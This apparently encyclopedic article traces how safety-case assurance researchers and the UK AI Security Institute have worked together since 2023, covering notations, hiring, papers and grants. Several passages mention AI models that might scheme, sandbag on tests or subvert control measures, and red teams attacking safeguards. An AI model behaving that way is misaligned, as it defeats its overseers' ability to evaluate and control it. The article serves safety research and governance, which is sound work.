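# How safety-critical assurance researchers and frontier AI safety institutes have worked together since 2023

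## Safety cases, assurance researchers and AI safety institutes

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases before they build or operate something dangerous, and a regulator or independent reviewer usually checks them. Assurance researchers are the engineers and academics who study how to justify confidence that a system is safe. In November 2023 the British government set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to study frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The institute soon adopted safety cases as one of its methods. Since then, interactions between the two communities have ranged from hiring to open criticism.

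### The definition and its history

Both communities quote the definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, the British military's standard for managing the safety of its equipment. The definition appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case*. It describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The evidence has to make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe", and only "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for a helicopter that trains pilots over farmland does not cover the same helicopter landing on a ship at night. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), project teams begin the case when they set the first requirements and keep revising it while the equipment is in service.

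Safety cases are unusual in including an explicit argument that a system is safe. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) compares them with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software safe. Rushby does not think this approach has worked badly. As of 2015, investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements, but none to faulty software. But a checklist is based on experience with earlier systems, so it becomes less useful as new systems grow less like them. This is much of the appeal of safety cases for frontier AI, where each generation of models can do things that the last could not.

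British nuclear engineers have written safety cases for reactor designs since the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law required them to do so. The early cases were narratives about the design. In the late 1970s Britain considered switching to an American type of reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers found they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument leading from the evidence to the safety goal.

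Britain's offshore oil industry came next, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases, and regulations that took effect on 31 May 1993 required them, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the industry had fallen by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to safety cases, since the inquiry also led to other reforms. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works in any industry, although most practitioners consider it effective.

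### A safety case for a kettle

An electric kettle is enough to show the parts. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) is a notation that links claims to evidence through explicit arguments. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, an argument describes the approach to supporting it, and evidence is a reference to something like a test report. An invented case for one hazard, a kettle that someone switches on empty, could look like this:

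| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The kettle will not start a fire if someone switches it on empty in a home kitchen. |
| Argument | An empty kettle can start a fire only by overheating, so it is enough to show that the power goes off in time. |
| Subclaim | The cut-out switch turns the power off before any part gets dangerously hot. |
| Evidence | A test report: engineers switched on 200 new kettles empty, and every cut-out worked. |
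| Defeater | The engineers tested only new kettles. After two years in a hard-water area, limescale may slow the switch. |

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim or a step in a safety case might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a stricter form of CAE, takes two kinds of defeater from philosophy. The limescale worry is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the test is poor support for the subclaim, because new kettles would pass whether or not old ones do, but it does not show that the kettle is dangerous. A fire brigade's report of this model burning on a worktop would be a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim itself.

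The manufacturer now has to resolve this defeater, for example by testing kettles with two years of scale in them and changing the switch if they fail. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters with the search for hazards in ordinary safety engineering. In both, somebody has to look for problems and record what they found and how they dealt with it. Otherwise the safety case will suffer from confirmation bias, because its writers set out to show that the system is safe.

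In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claim and the subclaim would each be a goal, drawn as a rectangle. The argument would be a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram between them, and the test report would be a solution, drawn as a circle at the bottom. Arrows would run down from each goal to its support, whereas CAE's arrows run up. The words "in a home kitchen" would move to a separate context box attached to the top goal.

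Neither kind of diagram makes the argument any better. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains, warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of what it depicts. Most steps in a real case are inductive, meaning the evidence strongly supports the claim without proving it. Rushby points out that there is no generally accepted method for measuring how strong such an argument is. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same safety case, and no calculation will settle the matter.

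### The assurance researchers

GSN came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, mainly from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis. In 1995, Kelly and two colleagues reported that when they read industrial safety cases written in ordinary prose, they always had to annotate and cross-reference them to find the argument. The argument was often convincing, but readers had to piece it together themselves. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes GSN as now the most common of the notations, and lists rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that widely use safety cases.

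Work on CAE is centred in London, at the consultancy Adelard and at City St George's, University of London (formerly City, University of London). Robin Bloomfield has worked at both. Adelard also sells software that many engineers use to draw safety cases in GSN as well as its own notation.

The third centre is SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, where Rushby worked on software for aircraft. NASA funded the 2015 report through a subcontract with Boeing.

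These researchers form a small circle. In the acknowledgements of that report, Rushby thanks Bloomfield in London and Kelly and John McDermid in York for the history of the subject. The listed contributors to the GSN standard include York, Adelard, the Ministry of Defence and manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales. The researchers disagree with one another, sometimes sharply. Rushby regards the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's influence on the field as unfortunate, though Toulmin's model of argument shaped both GSN and CAE.

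### The AI safety institutes and the companies' promises

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described AISI as the first state-backed body of its kind and gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Other governments also set up institutes. AISI was not to be a regulator, and ministers wrote that it would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. It had no power to require safety cases from AI developers, whereas offshore operators must by law submit them to HSE. Ministers did expect the institute's tests of safeguards to draw on expertise from safety-critical infrastructure.

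The AI Security Institute's page *Safety cases at AISI* reproduces the definition from Standard 00-56 and mentions both GSN and CAE. The page uses the institute's later name, which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave it on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, but the announcement ruled out a focus on bias, whereas the 2023 plan had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate. The most severe risks, for which AISI wanted safety cases, stayed within its remit.

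At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the UK government announced. Those that had not already published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on what levels of AI risk it will not accept and how it will stay below them. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had compared the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, partly adapted from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance.

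Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, distinguish a safety framework, which covers every frontier model that a company makes, from a safety case, which covers one system in one setting. In its framework, a company might commit to extra safeguards once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The safety case for a particular model would have to show that the model falls short of that threshold. It would also have to show that staying below the threshold keeps the risk acceptable, which a company can't establish just by following its framework.

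The phrase "a given application" fits frontier models poorly, because millions of people use them for many different purposes. Buhl and colleagues interpret it broadly, so that the setting includes who can access the model and how, and may well be open-ended public use.

### Four types of argument

What could a developer argue about such a system? The usual answer comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who sort the possible arguments into four types:

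- **Inability:** the model cannot do the harmful thing in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model might be able to do it, but monitoring, restricted access and similar measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do it despite the measures, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

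Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable. The kettle's maker relied on something like control, because the element can get hot enough to start a fire and the cut-out prevents it. An inability argument would need an element too weak to start a fire.

None of the four types specifies how safe a system must be. American aviation authorities require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Writers on frontier AI have offered only illustrative thresholds. Clymer and colleagues suggest a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over a system's deployment, with thousands of deaths as one example of a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues, in a sample safety case, treat a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as already unacceptable. For a one-year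 deployment, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand.

### Degrees of closeness

Clymer and colleagues borrowed GSN and a standard method of failure analysis from safety engineering, yet none of the four gave an assurance centre as their affiliation. Methods can travel through print alone, so a shared vocabulary is poor evidence that two groups have worked together. Better evidence is a record of who dealt with whom. The contacts between assurance researchers and AI safety institutes fall into six kinds, from the closest to the most distant:

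| Kind of contact | What happens | What it commits the two sides to |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | An institute hires an assurance researcher. | The researcher works on the institute's problems, under its direction. |
| Co-authorship | People from both sides sign the same text. | Each has to accept what the other wrote. |
| Funding | An institute pays for an assurance project. | They agree on a topic, and the researcher reaches the conclusions. |
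| Convening | One side brings both together at a meeting. | Each hears the other and can reply, usually for a day or two. |
| Advice | A researcher comments on a draft or sits on a panel. | The institute asks, and may ignore the answer. |
| Published comment without contact | One side writes about the other's published work. | Nothing. The other side need not even read it. |

Only the first five count as collaboration, because each requires both sides to act. For example, an institute offers a job and a researcher accepts it, or an institute sends out a draft and a researcher returns comments. Either side can publish a comment on the other's paper without the other's involvement. Such a comment may still be more important, because a severe critique from a stranger can change a method more than a polite meeting with an advisory panel can. The closeness of a contact therefore doesn't show how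 much effect it had.

The middle of the ranking is debatable. A funder who never reads the results is arguably further from the researcher than an institute that rewrites a draft on an adviser's recommendation. The ranking is based on what each kind of contact commits people to at the outset, which is easier to establish from the record than how well they got on. The same ranking applies when the partner is an AI developer. A relationship that fits two kinds is classed as the closer one, so a researcher who advises an institute and then publishes a paper with its staff counts as a co-author.

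## Recruitment and safety case work inside the UK institute

Employment is the closest of the six kinds of contact, and AISI had many jobs to fill. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, joined the British government in June 2023, the department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher. Eleven months later, AISI reported having more than 30 technical researchers and named Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield, Yarin Gal and Jade Leung as their leaders. None of the four was a safety engineer. Irving, who took charge of the work on safety cases, had spent ten years on AI and machine learning. He recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

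### The plan of August 2024

Irving set out his plan in the AI Security Institute's post *Safety cases at AISI* on 23 August 2024. Developers could argue that the models of 2024 were safe by using tests to show they were too weak to do certain kinds of severe harm. Irving thought much more capable models might need other arguments, and nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for one. He was most concerned that people might lose control of a model altogether.

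He proposed starting with safety case sketches, which are partial safety cases that each cover one method or risk and use assumed details to show what a full case would need. For example, a developer might want to argue that its monitoring and access restrictions would contain a hostile model. It could hire a red team to test these safeguards by trying to break them. To sketch this safety case, the writer has to decide where the model is running, which controls surround it, and whether the red team may keep trying attacks until one works.

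Much of this is guesswork, which makes a sketch less widely usable than a safety case template, an argument structure that developers fill in with evidence about their own systems. But critics can find holes more easily in a detailed proposal than in a general one. Irving wanted some sketches and some templates.

AISI was to be a hub for this research. Its staff would write sketches, advise other people who were writing them, and look for weaknesses in the results. Several partners had already started work with the institute:

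- two frontier AI labs, which Irving did not name
- Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, on evaluations that look inside a model
- Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, on AI control
- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), on the types of evidence that a safety case can use
- another unnamed organisation, on using AI to automate safety research

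All the partners named in the post work on AI safety or AI governance. Irving mentions assurance researchers only near the end, where he writes that AISI was "talking with a variety of researchers in system safety" and in related fields such as forecasting. He does not say who they were or what they discussed, and their role was at most advisory.

Irving put machine learning first because researchers disagreed about questions on which an expert in reactor protection has no special authority. These questions were whether capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to control them, whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, even with AI assistance, and whether formal proofs of safety would ever be practical for frontier models. Irving saw some use in GSN and CAE because they give a standard way to write down an incomplete argument. But he was unsure how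 much structure suited AI, and he expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

Another obstacle on his list was much closer to the assurance researchers' own work. A red team's failure to break a safeguard is good evidence only if the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that the search was reliable. The limescale worry about the kettle involves the same kind of reasoning. Safety engineers have long experience with such arguments, so their knowledge would have carried over quite directly.

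### The job advertisements

The post ended with an appeal for applicants. AISI planned to hire machine-learning research scientists first, and later add people for the "sociotechnical" parts of safety cases, which concern how a company is run and how people use its systems.

AISI's advertisement for the research scientists, which closed on 29 September 2024, listed eight areas of required experience. One was "Safety cases or safety systems knowledge". The others were frontier model architecture, frontier model training, AI safety research, research science, choosing research problems, written communication, and spoken communication.

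The advertisement also said that good candidates might have done machine-learning research, trained or fine-tuned large language models, or published prominent papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. AISI did not expect anyone to have done all of this, but the list did not include experience in a safety-critical industry. Someone who had spent twenty years writing safety cases for reactors would have been strong in one of the eight required areas and weak in at least two, and would probably have been a weaker candidate than a machine-learning researcher who had read a few papers on safety cases.

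AISI offered salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority, and told applicants that early hires could help shape the team's strategy. They might write a comprehensive safety case for one hazard, develop new methods of AI control, or organise workshops. They would also help decide what form safety cases for AI should take, a question that researchers at York and Adelard had been studying for about thirty years.

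A later advertisement, online by February 2026, was more open to people from other fields. AISI wanted experience of producing "threat models, risk analyses, safety cases, or similar structured analytical work", which could come from AI safety, cybersecurity, national security "or another domain". An aviation engineer could meet this description without having trained a language model. But safety cases were now only one example among several, so an applicant could get the job without knowing anything about them.

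### The people who joined

AISI's papers, posts and advertisements on safety cases do not name any employee or secondee who had previously worked on safety assurance for aircraft, reactors, railways or vehicles. The institute may have employed such people without naming them, but if any worked on safety cases, they do not seem to be credited as authors.

The clearest documented case of recruitment is Marie Buhl, who came from AI governance. She was the lead author of GovAI's *Safety cases for frontier AI* in October 2024, and that November she still listed GovAI as her affiliation on a paper with AISI staff. By February 2025 she was writing for AISI, and in May 2025 she listed both organisations.

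Buhl had at least read widely in the assurance literature. In the GovAI paper, Buhl and colleagues discuss the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. They conclude from other industries that safety cases need a capable reviewer, or errors and confirmation bias will go uncorrected. The reviewer should ideally understand both frontier AI and risk assessment. Judging by the people it named, AISI was much stronger in AI than in risk assessment.

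Irving did not stay in charge throughout. By March 2026, AISI was describing him on its website as its former chief scientist.

### A method for developers

AISI published two more posts about safety cases after Irving's, on 14 November 2024 and 10 February 2025. The February post introduced the institute's main statement of method, *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton, Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Irving, who were all at AISI by then. They wrote it for companies that had published a safety framework and now had to show that a particular model complied with it.

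In the post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, break the task into three parts. The developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The developer then puts the safety case through a review:

1. A writer drafts the safety case and sends it to a red team.
2. The red team looks for flaws. It either returns the draft with feedback or approves it and passes it on.
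3. A decision-maker, such as the company's leadership, reads the approved version. The decision-maker can also return it with feedback, or can accept it and act on it.

The red team in this procedure attacks the argument rather than the safeguards, which were the target in Irving's example. The developer can use its own staff for this or send the safety case to a third party.

The authors expect companies to use safety cases at several points in a model's life. While building a model, engineers might consult a draft to decide whether to train the model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank. If somebody posts a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) on social media after release, the company's incident team could check whether the safety case from the time of release allowed for this kind of attack, and decide whether to strengthen the safeguards. The Ministry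 of Defence similarly starts a safety case early and revises it while the equipment is in service.

Much of the method comes from assurance. Its three parts are those of CAE under slightly different names, and they also match the definition in Standard 00-56. The post cites four earlier works to support its description of safety cases as a widely used technique, including one by Bloomfield and colleagues and another on driverless vehicles. In the post, at least, the older literature serves mainly to show that the method is respectable, rather than to work through a difficulty.

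AISI's method differs most from practice in Britain's older industries at the review stage. An offshore operator has to satisfy HSE, which can refuse to accept its safety case. Under AISI's method, one company can employ the writer, the red team and the decision-maker. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think safety cases are, for now, probably most useful for decisions inside companies, though they can imagine developers sharing them with outsiders or publishing them later. That focus was realistic, since AISI was not a regulator, but it leaves open how independent the red team would be. According to the GovAI paper, an internal safety team knows the model but is not very independent, while an ethics board is more independent but has less time and less practical experience with frontier models.

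The authors are frank that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They list four problems of method:

- how to word the top-level claim
- which notation works best for frontier AI
- how to quantify confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and evaluations generalise

They add several questions about machine learning. Developers need to know how far they can rely on tests of a model's capabilities, and whether testers are getting the best performance out of it. A future model might also "sandbag", or do badly on a test on purpose.

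Sandbagging has no obvious counterpart in conventional systems such as railway signals, but the methodological problems are more familiar to assurance researchers. Rushby had raised the difficulty of quantifying confidence in 2015, and researchers in the field still use both GSN and CAE. Hiring an assurance researcher might have saved AISI from trying approaches that had already failed, but it would not have given the institute ready answers to these problems.

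Buhl, Hilton and colleagues hope to solve many of these problems by writing more sketches and templates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), a critique from outside AISI, instead starts from existing safety assurance methods.

### The papers and their contributors

AISI's November 2024 post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, described the safety case work it planned. For current models, developers could argue that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. For models of medium capability, they would also need safeguards against misuse. The hardest safety cases would be for highly capable models that might sandbag or try to subvert their safeguards. AISI said it would have to build on best practice from other industries and adapt it to AI.

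The papers by AISI and its partners fit this plan fairly closely. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers inability, with cyber-attacks as its example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards, and by December 2025 AISI was listing safety cases for safeguards among its Safeguard Analysis Team's publications. Three sketches deal with models that might work against their developers, including *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) and a sketch on AI control by Korbak and colleagues (2025).

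The third, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system for its own research. The company has trained the system in debates designed to make honesty the winning strategy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue that the system has learned to debate well, that good debating makes it mostly honest, that further training during use keeps it that way, and that a few errors could not cause a disaster. They concede that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

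The table lists these papers with the two general ones, in order of date. MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.

| Paper | Date | Authors' affiliations | Notation | Assurance researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl, Sett and colleagues, on safety cases in general | October 2024 | GovAI | A simple hierarchy of claims | None among the authors or in the acknowledgements |
| Balesni and colleagues, on scheming | November 2024 | Apollo Research, AISI, Redwood Research and others | CAE, in an appendix | None among the authors |
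| Goemans and colleagues, on cyber inability | November 2024 | GovAI, AISI | CAE | Robin Bloomfield, in the acknowledgements |
| Korbak and colleagues, on control | January 2025 | AISI, Redwood Research | CAE | None among the authors |
| Hilton and colleagues, on method | February 2025 | AISI | Choice left open | None among the authors |
| Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, on debate | May 2025 | AISI, GovAI, New York University | CAE | None among the authors or in the acknowledgements |
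| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, on misuse safeguards | May 2025 | Redwood Research, MATS, MIT, AISI | Nested, numbered claims | None among the authors |

The only assurance researcher in the table is Bloomfield, one of 23 people whom Goemans and colleagues thank for feedback and input, which counts as advice on the scale of closeness. No assurance researcher co-authored any of the seven papers.

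A small group wrote the seven papers, and Buhl, Hilton, Irving and Korbak each signed four of them. Members of the group also commented on each other's work. Buhl and her GovAI co-authors thank Hilton, and the debate sketch acknowledges Joshua Clymer, an author of three of the other papers. Close colleagues can be good critics of a claim about machine learning, but they are less likely to notice a weakness in the form of argument that they all use.

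CAE, by contrast, spread easily. Four of the seven papers use it, although none has an author from Adelard or City. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say they followed the cyber and control papers in choosing it, and cite a 2014 paper by Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova for the notation. After the first team adopted CAE, later teams could learn it from colleagues and published work.

Safety culture received much less attention. In its November 2024 post, AISI said that a full safety case, even for a current model, would include sociotechnical arguments, for example that the company has an appropriate safety culture and that its staff have the right knowledge and training. Irving had promised in August to build up the institute's capacity in this area. None of the seven papers is mainly about safety culture, although aviation and nuclear engineers have far more experience with it than machine-learning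 researchers do.

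## Advisory roles, grants and institutes outside the United Kingdom

Before AISI existed, safety engineers at the University of York asked policymakers to make use of people like them. They worked in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The programme published guidance for regulators and policymakers on 19 October 2023, about two weeks before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The centre, which succeeded the programme, opened in April 2024.

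### York's requests before the Bletchley summit

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK* contains three requests, under the headings of evidence, community and skills.

York wanted policymakers to require safety cases as evidence of AI safety. It expected safety cases to build public trust and give companies a clear path to deployment. AISI took up safety cases ten months later, though it had no power to require them. It is hard to tell whether York influenced that decision. Clymer and colleagues had published a detailed proposal in March 2024, and Clymer later wrote papers with AISI staff, which nobody at York did.

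The second request was to use Britain's existing safety experts. York argued that they could help build safety in from the start, consider the whole system and shape the safety culture around AI. AISI's early recruitment did little to meet this request.

York also asked for training for people in industry, regulation and policy, adapted to their sector and existing knowledge. This training matters because an official who can't tell a strong safety argument from a weak one will get little out of reading a safety case.

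The guidance was only published comment. The programme's director, John McDermid, dealt more directly with the government, though he at most advised a ministry. He had worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years, and in the early 2000s he studied neural networks that controlled engines for Rolls-Royce. He spoke at two fringe events of the Bletchley summit, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team*. He also reviewed the government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

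### McDermid and the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support an international report on the science of AI safety, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. McDermid was a Senior Adviser for the interim version, published in time for the Seoul summit of May 2024. He was also a Senior Adviser for the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

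There were 32 Senior Advisers in 2025 and 24 in 2026. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. McDermid was the only adviser from York, Adelard, City St George's or SRI.

For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to the Senior Advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so a Senior Adviser could object to a passage but not remove it.

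McDermid's role counts as advisory because both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. This applies even though the recommended citation for the 2026 edition also includes his name, which makes him look like a co-author.

McDermid's comments went to Bengio's writers, so he was not really advising AISI either, although its staff ran the process. AISI provided most of the report's secretariat, with eight staff in 2025 and nine in 2026, and a smaller group came from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In his 2025 foreword, Bengio thanks the British government for its operational support and for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

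Geoffrey Irving, AISI's head of safety case work, also commented on the 2025 edition and is thanked in its acknowledgements. He and the director of the York centre therefore both contributed to the same text, though neither had to read the other's comments.

### What the two editions say about safety cases

The 2025 edition covers safety engineering in some detail under the heading "Lessons from other fields". Bengio describes several methods that AI developers might borrow. One, called "safety of the intended function", deals with systems that cause harm while working as designed. For example, a driverless car's camera might have no faults and still be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

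Another method comes from nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to estimate the probability of particular accidents and keep it below a set limit. Bengio sees a democratic advantage in this because a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable. The method is not yet typical for general-purpose AI because the risks are hard to quantify.

Bengio also discusses AMLAS, a method that York's own programme published in 2021 for building safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components. He suggests that AMLAS "may also be useful for general-purpose AI", but adds that such ideas need further work before they can carry over from traditional AI.

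Bengio's paragraph on safety cases emphasises that the burden of proof is on the developer, who has to show that its product stays within the regulator's limits. An outsider can then check the argument. His example is an inability argument about an AI system on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. He also writes that developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software have to produce safety cases. This is too broad, since DO-178C does not require one for aircraft software.

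Bengio warns in the paragraph that a regulator needs enough expertise and resources to evaluate a safety case, which was also part of York's reason for requesting training. He also warns that a safety case may leave out important risks, citing Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 and an article by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a red team of outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the developer's safety case. This has the same purpose as Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters, but the work would be done by people with no stake in the system's release.

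The 2026 edition has a narrower scope. Its chapter on risk management includes safety cases in a table of 14 methods for analysing and evaluating risk, alongside benchmarks, audits and the Delphi method of surveying experts. In a two-sentence entry, Bengio and colleagues define a safety case much as Standard 00-56 does, and note that some developers' safety frameworks refer to the method. According to the glossary, developers or regulators can use a safety case to decide whether to deploy a system.

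By 2026, an international report that McDermid had advised on included a table entry on safety cases. The entry cites three publications on safety cases for frontier AI: AISI's statement of method, GovAI's paper and the paper by Clymer and colleagues. None of the three is by assurance researchers, such as those at York or Adelard.

Safety engineering is better represented in the next row of the table, on system safety analysis. Its references include the safety methods of Waymo, a driverless-car company, and work on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Engineers use STPA to look for accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has failed.

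McDermid's own influence on either edition cannot be measured, because the comments of individual advisers are not public. The mention of AMLAS may not be due to him, since it had been freely available for four years and any of the writers could have found it. York's researchers also published their views separately. In March 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) set out their own approach, with McDermid as one of its seven authors. In 2026 York published a critique of frontier AI safety cases.

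### AISI's grants

As well as hiring, AISI offered research funding through its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it announced at the Seoul summit. The grants were for research on protecting the society and infrastructure into which companies and public bodies were introducing AI. In its call for proposals, AISI encouraged safety engineers to apply. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* describes systemic AI safety as related to safety science within engineering. The institute wrote that it hoped "to bring together researchers from these and other communities".

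More than 300 groups applied. Over 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Twenty projects received up to £200,000 each, so the programme cost at most £4 million. None of the money went to York, Adelard, City St George's or SRI. Four of the projects came closest to safety engineering:

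| Recipient | Subject | Connection with safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's Science and Research Centre, with Emlyn Square | Safe AI in high-hazard environments | HSE decides whether to accept offshore safety cases |
| University of Nottingham | How to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them | Accident investigation is an old part of the field |
| Coventry University | Risks of using AI-generated data to develop autonomous vehicles | Driverless vehicles are a main subject of assurance research |
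| King's College London, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics | Skills for building safe cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control | The systems could injure people if they fail |

The HSE grant is the strongest example of an institute paying for work by safety specialists. AISI's own staff lacked HSE's decades of experience in reviewing other people's safety cases. McDermid had been a non-executive director of HSE and had advised it on regulating AI, although there is no sign that he was involved in this project.

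But the grant was for research on the use of AI in dangerous workplaces. An engineer on such a project might ask what happens if a refinery's operators rely on bad advice from an AI system. AISI's safety case papers were about whether a model could help a stranger carry out a cyber-attack or might resist its developer's control. Some methods would suit both problems, but the refinery already has a regulator, known hazards and an identifiable group of people who could get hurt.

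AISI later set up a Challenge Fund, its first under the new name. It again offered grants of up to £200,000 and was open to researchers worldwide. According to the government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund would support research on hardening critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control. The last of these is much closer to the subject of AISI's own safety cases.

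### York's grant for driverless cars

York did receive public money for research on frontier AI, but from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced the £460,000 grant in April 2025 in *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). The grant was less than 1% of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to develop AI with quantitative safety guarantees, but more than twice the largest amount that AISI offered under either of its schemes.

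The project, SAFER-ADS, is about whether a car could safely use frontier AI models to drive itself with no human ready to take over. Its leader, Simon Burton, spent decades in industry, including at Mercedes and Bosch, and led the development of an international standard on AI safety in road vehicles.

Existing assurance methods work best on components with a narrow job. If a component only has to recognise pedestrians, engineers can show it thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes. A frontier model might interpret the whole scene and decide that the car should let a hesitant cyclist go first. Engineers have no complete list of such situations to test, and people may disagree about the right answer in some of them.

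Burton's team planned to study this change of scale in simulated traffic. They would also write a safety case, compatible with existing automotive standards and regulation, for the whole driving system, although Burton argued that traditional software assurance was "insufficient for complex AI systems operating in ambiguous real-world scenarios".

This was York's second project in the ARIA programme. Radu Calinescu, who also joined SAFER-ADS, was already leading ULTIMATE, which develops mathematical models of systems that face two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can put a probability on some events, such as a sensor failing once in 10,000 hours. For others, such as which way another driver will turn, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. A guarantee that covers both kinds must give a probability of safety that holds whichever way the other driver turns.

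ARIA is not an AI safety institute, so neither grant counts as funding from one. The grants did, however, connect York with David Dalrymple, who directed the ARIA programme and is well known in AI safety. He had been a Senior Adviser to the 2025 international report at the same time as McDermid.

York's main funder was Lloyd's Register Foundation, which puts its grant to the partnership at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, about thirty times the value of SAFER-ADS. York could therefore keep working on AI safety without AISI's funding. This made it easier for York to criticise AISI's approach, but gave the two sides less reason to agree on a shared project.

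### Institutes outside Britain

McDermid (2025) writes in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* that he exchanged ideas with people from the British, Canadian, French and Japanese institutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He does not say what they discussed or mention a joint project with any of them, and the meetings count as convening.

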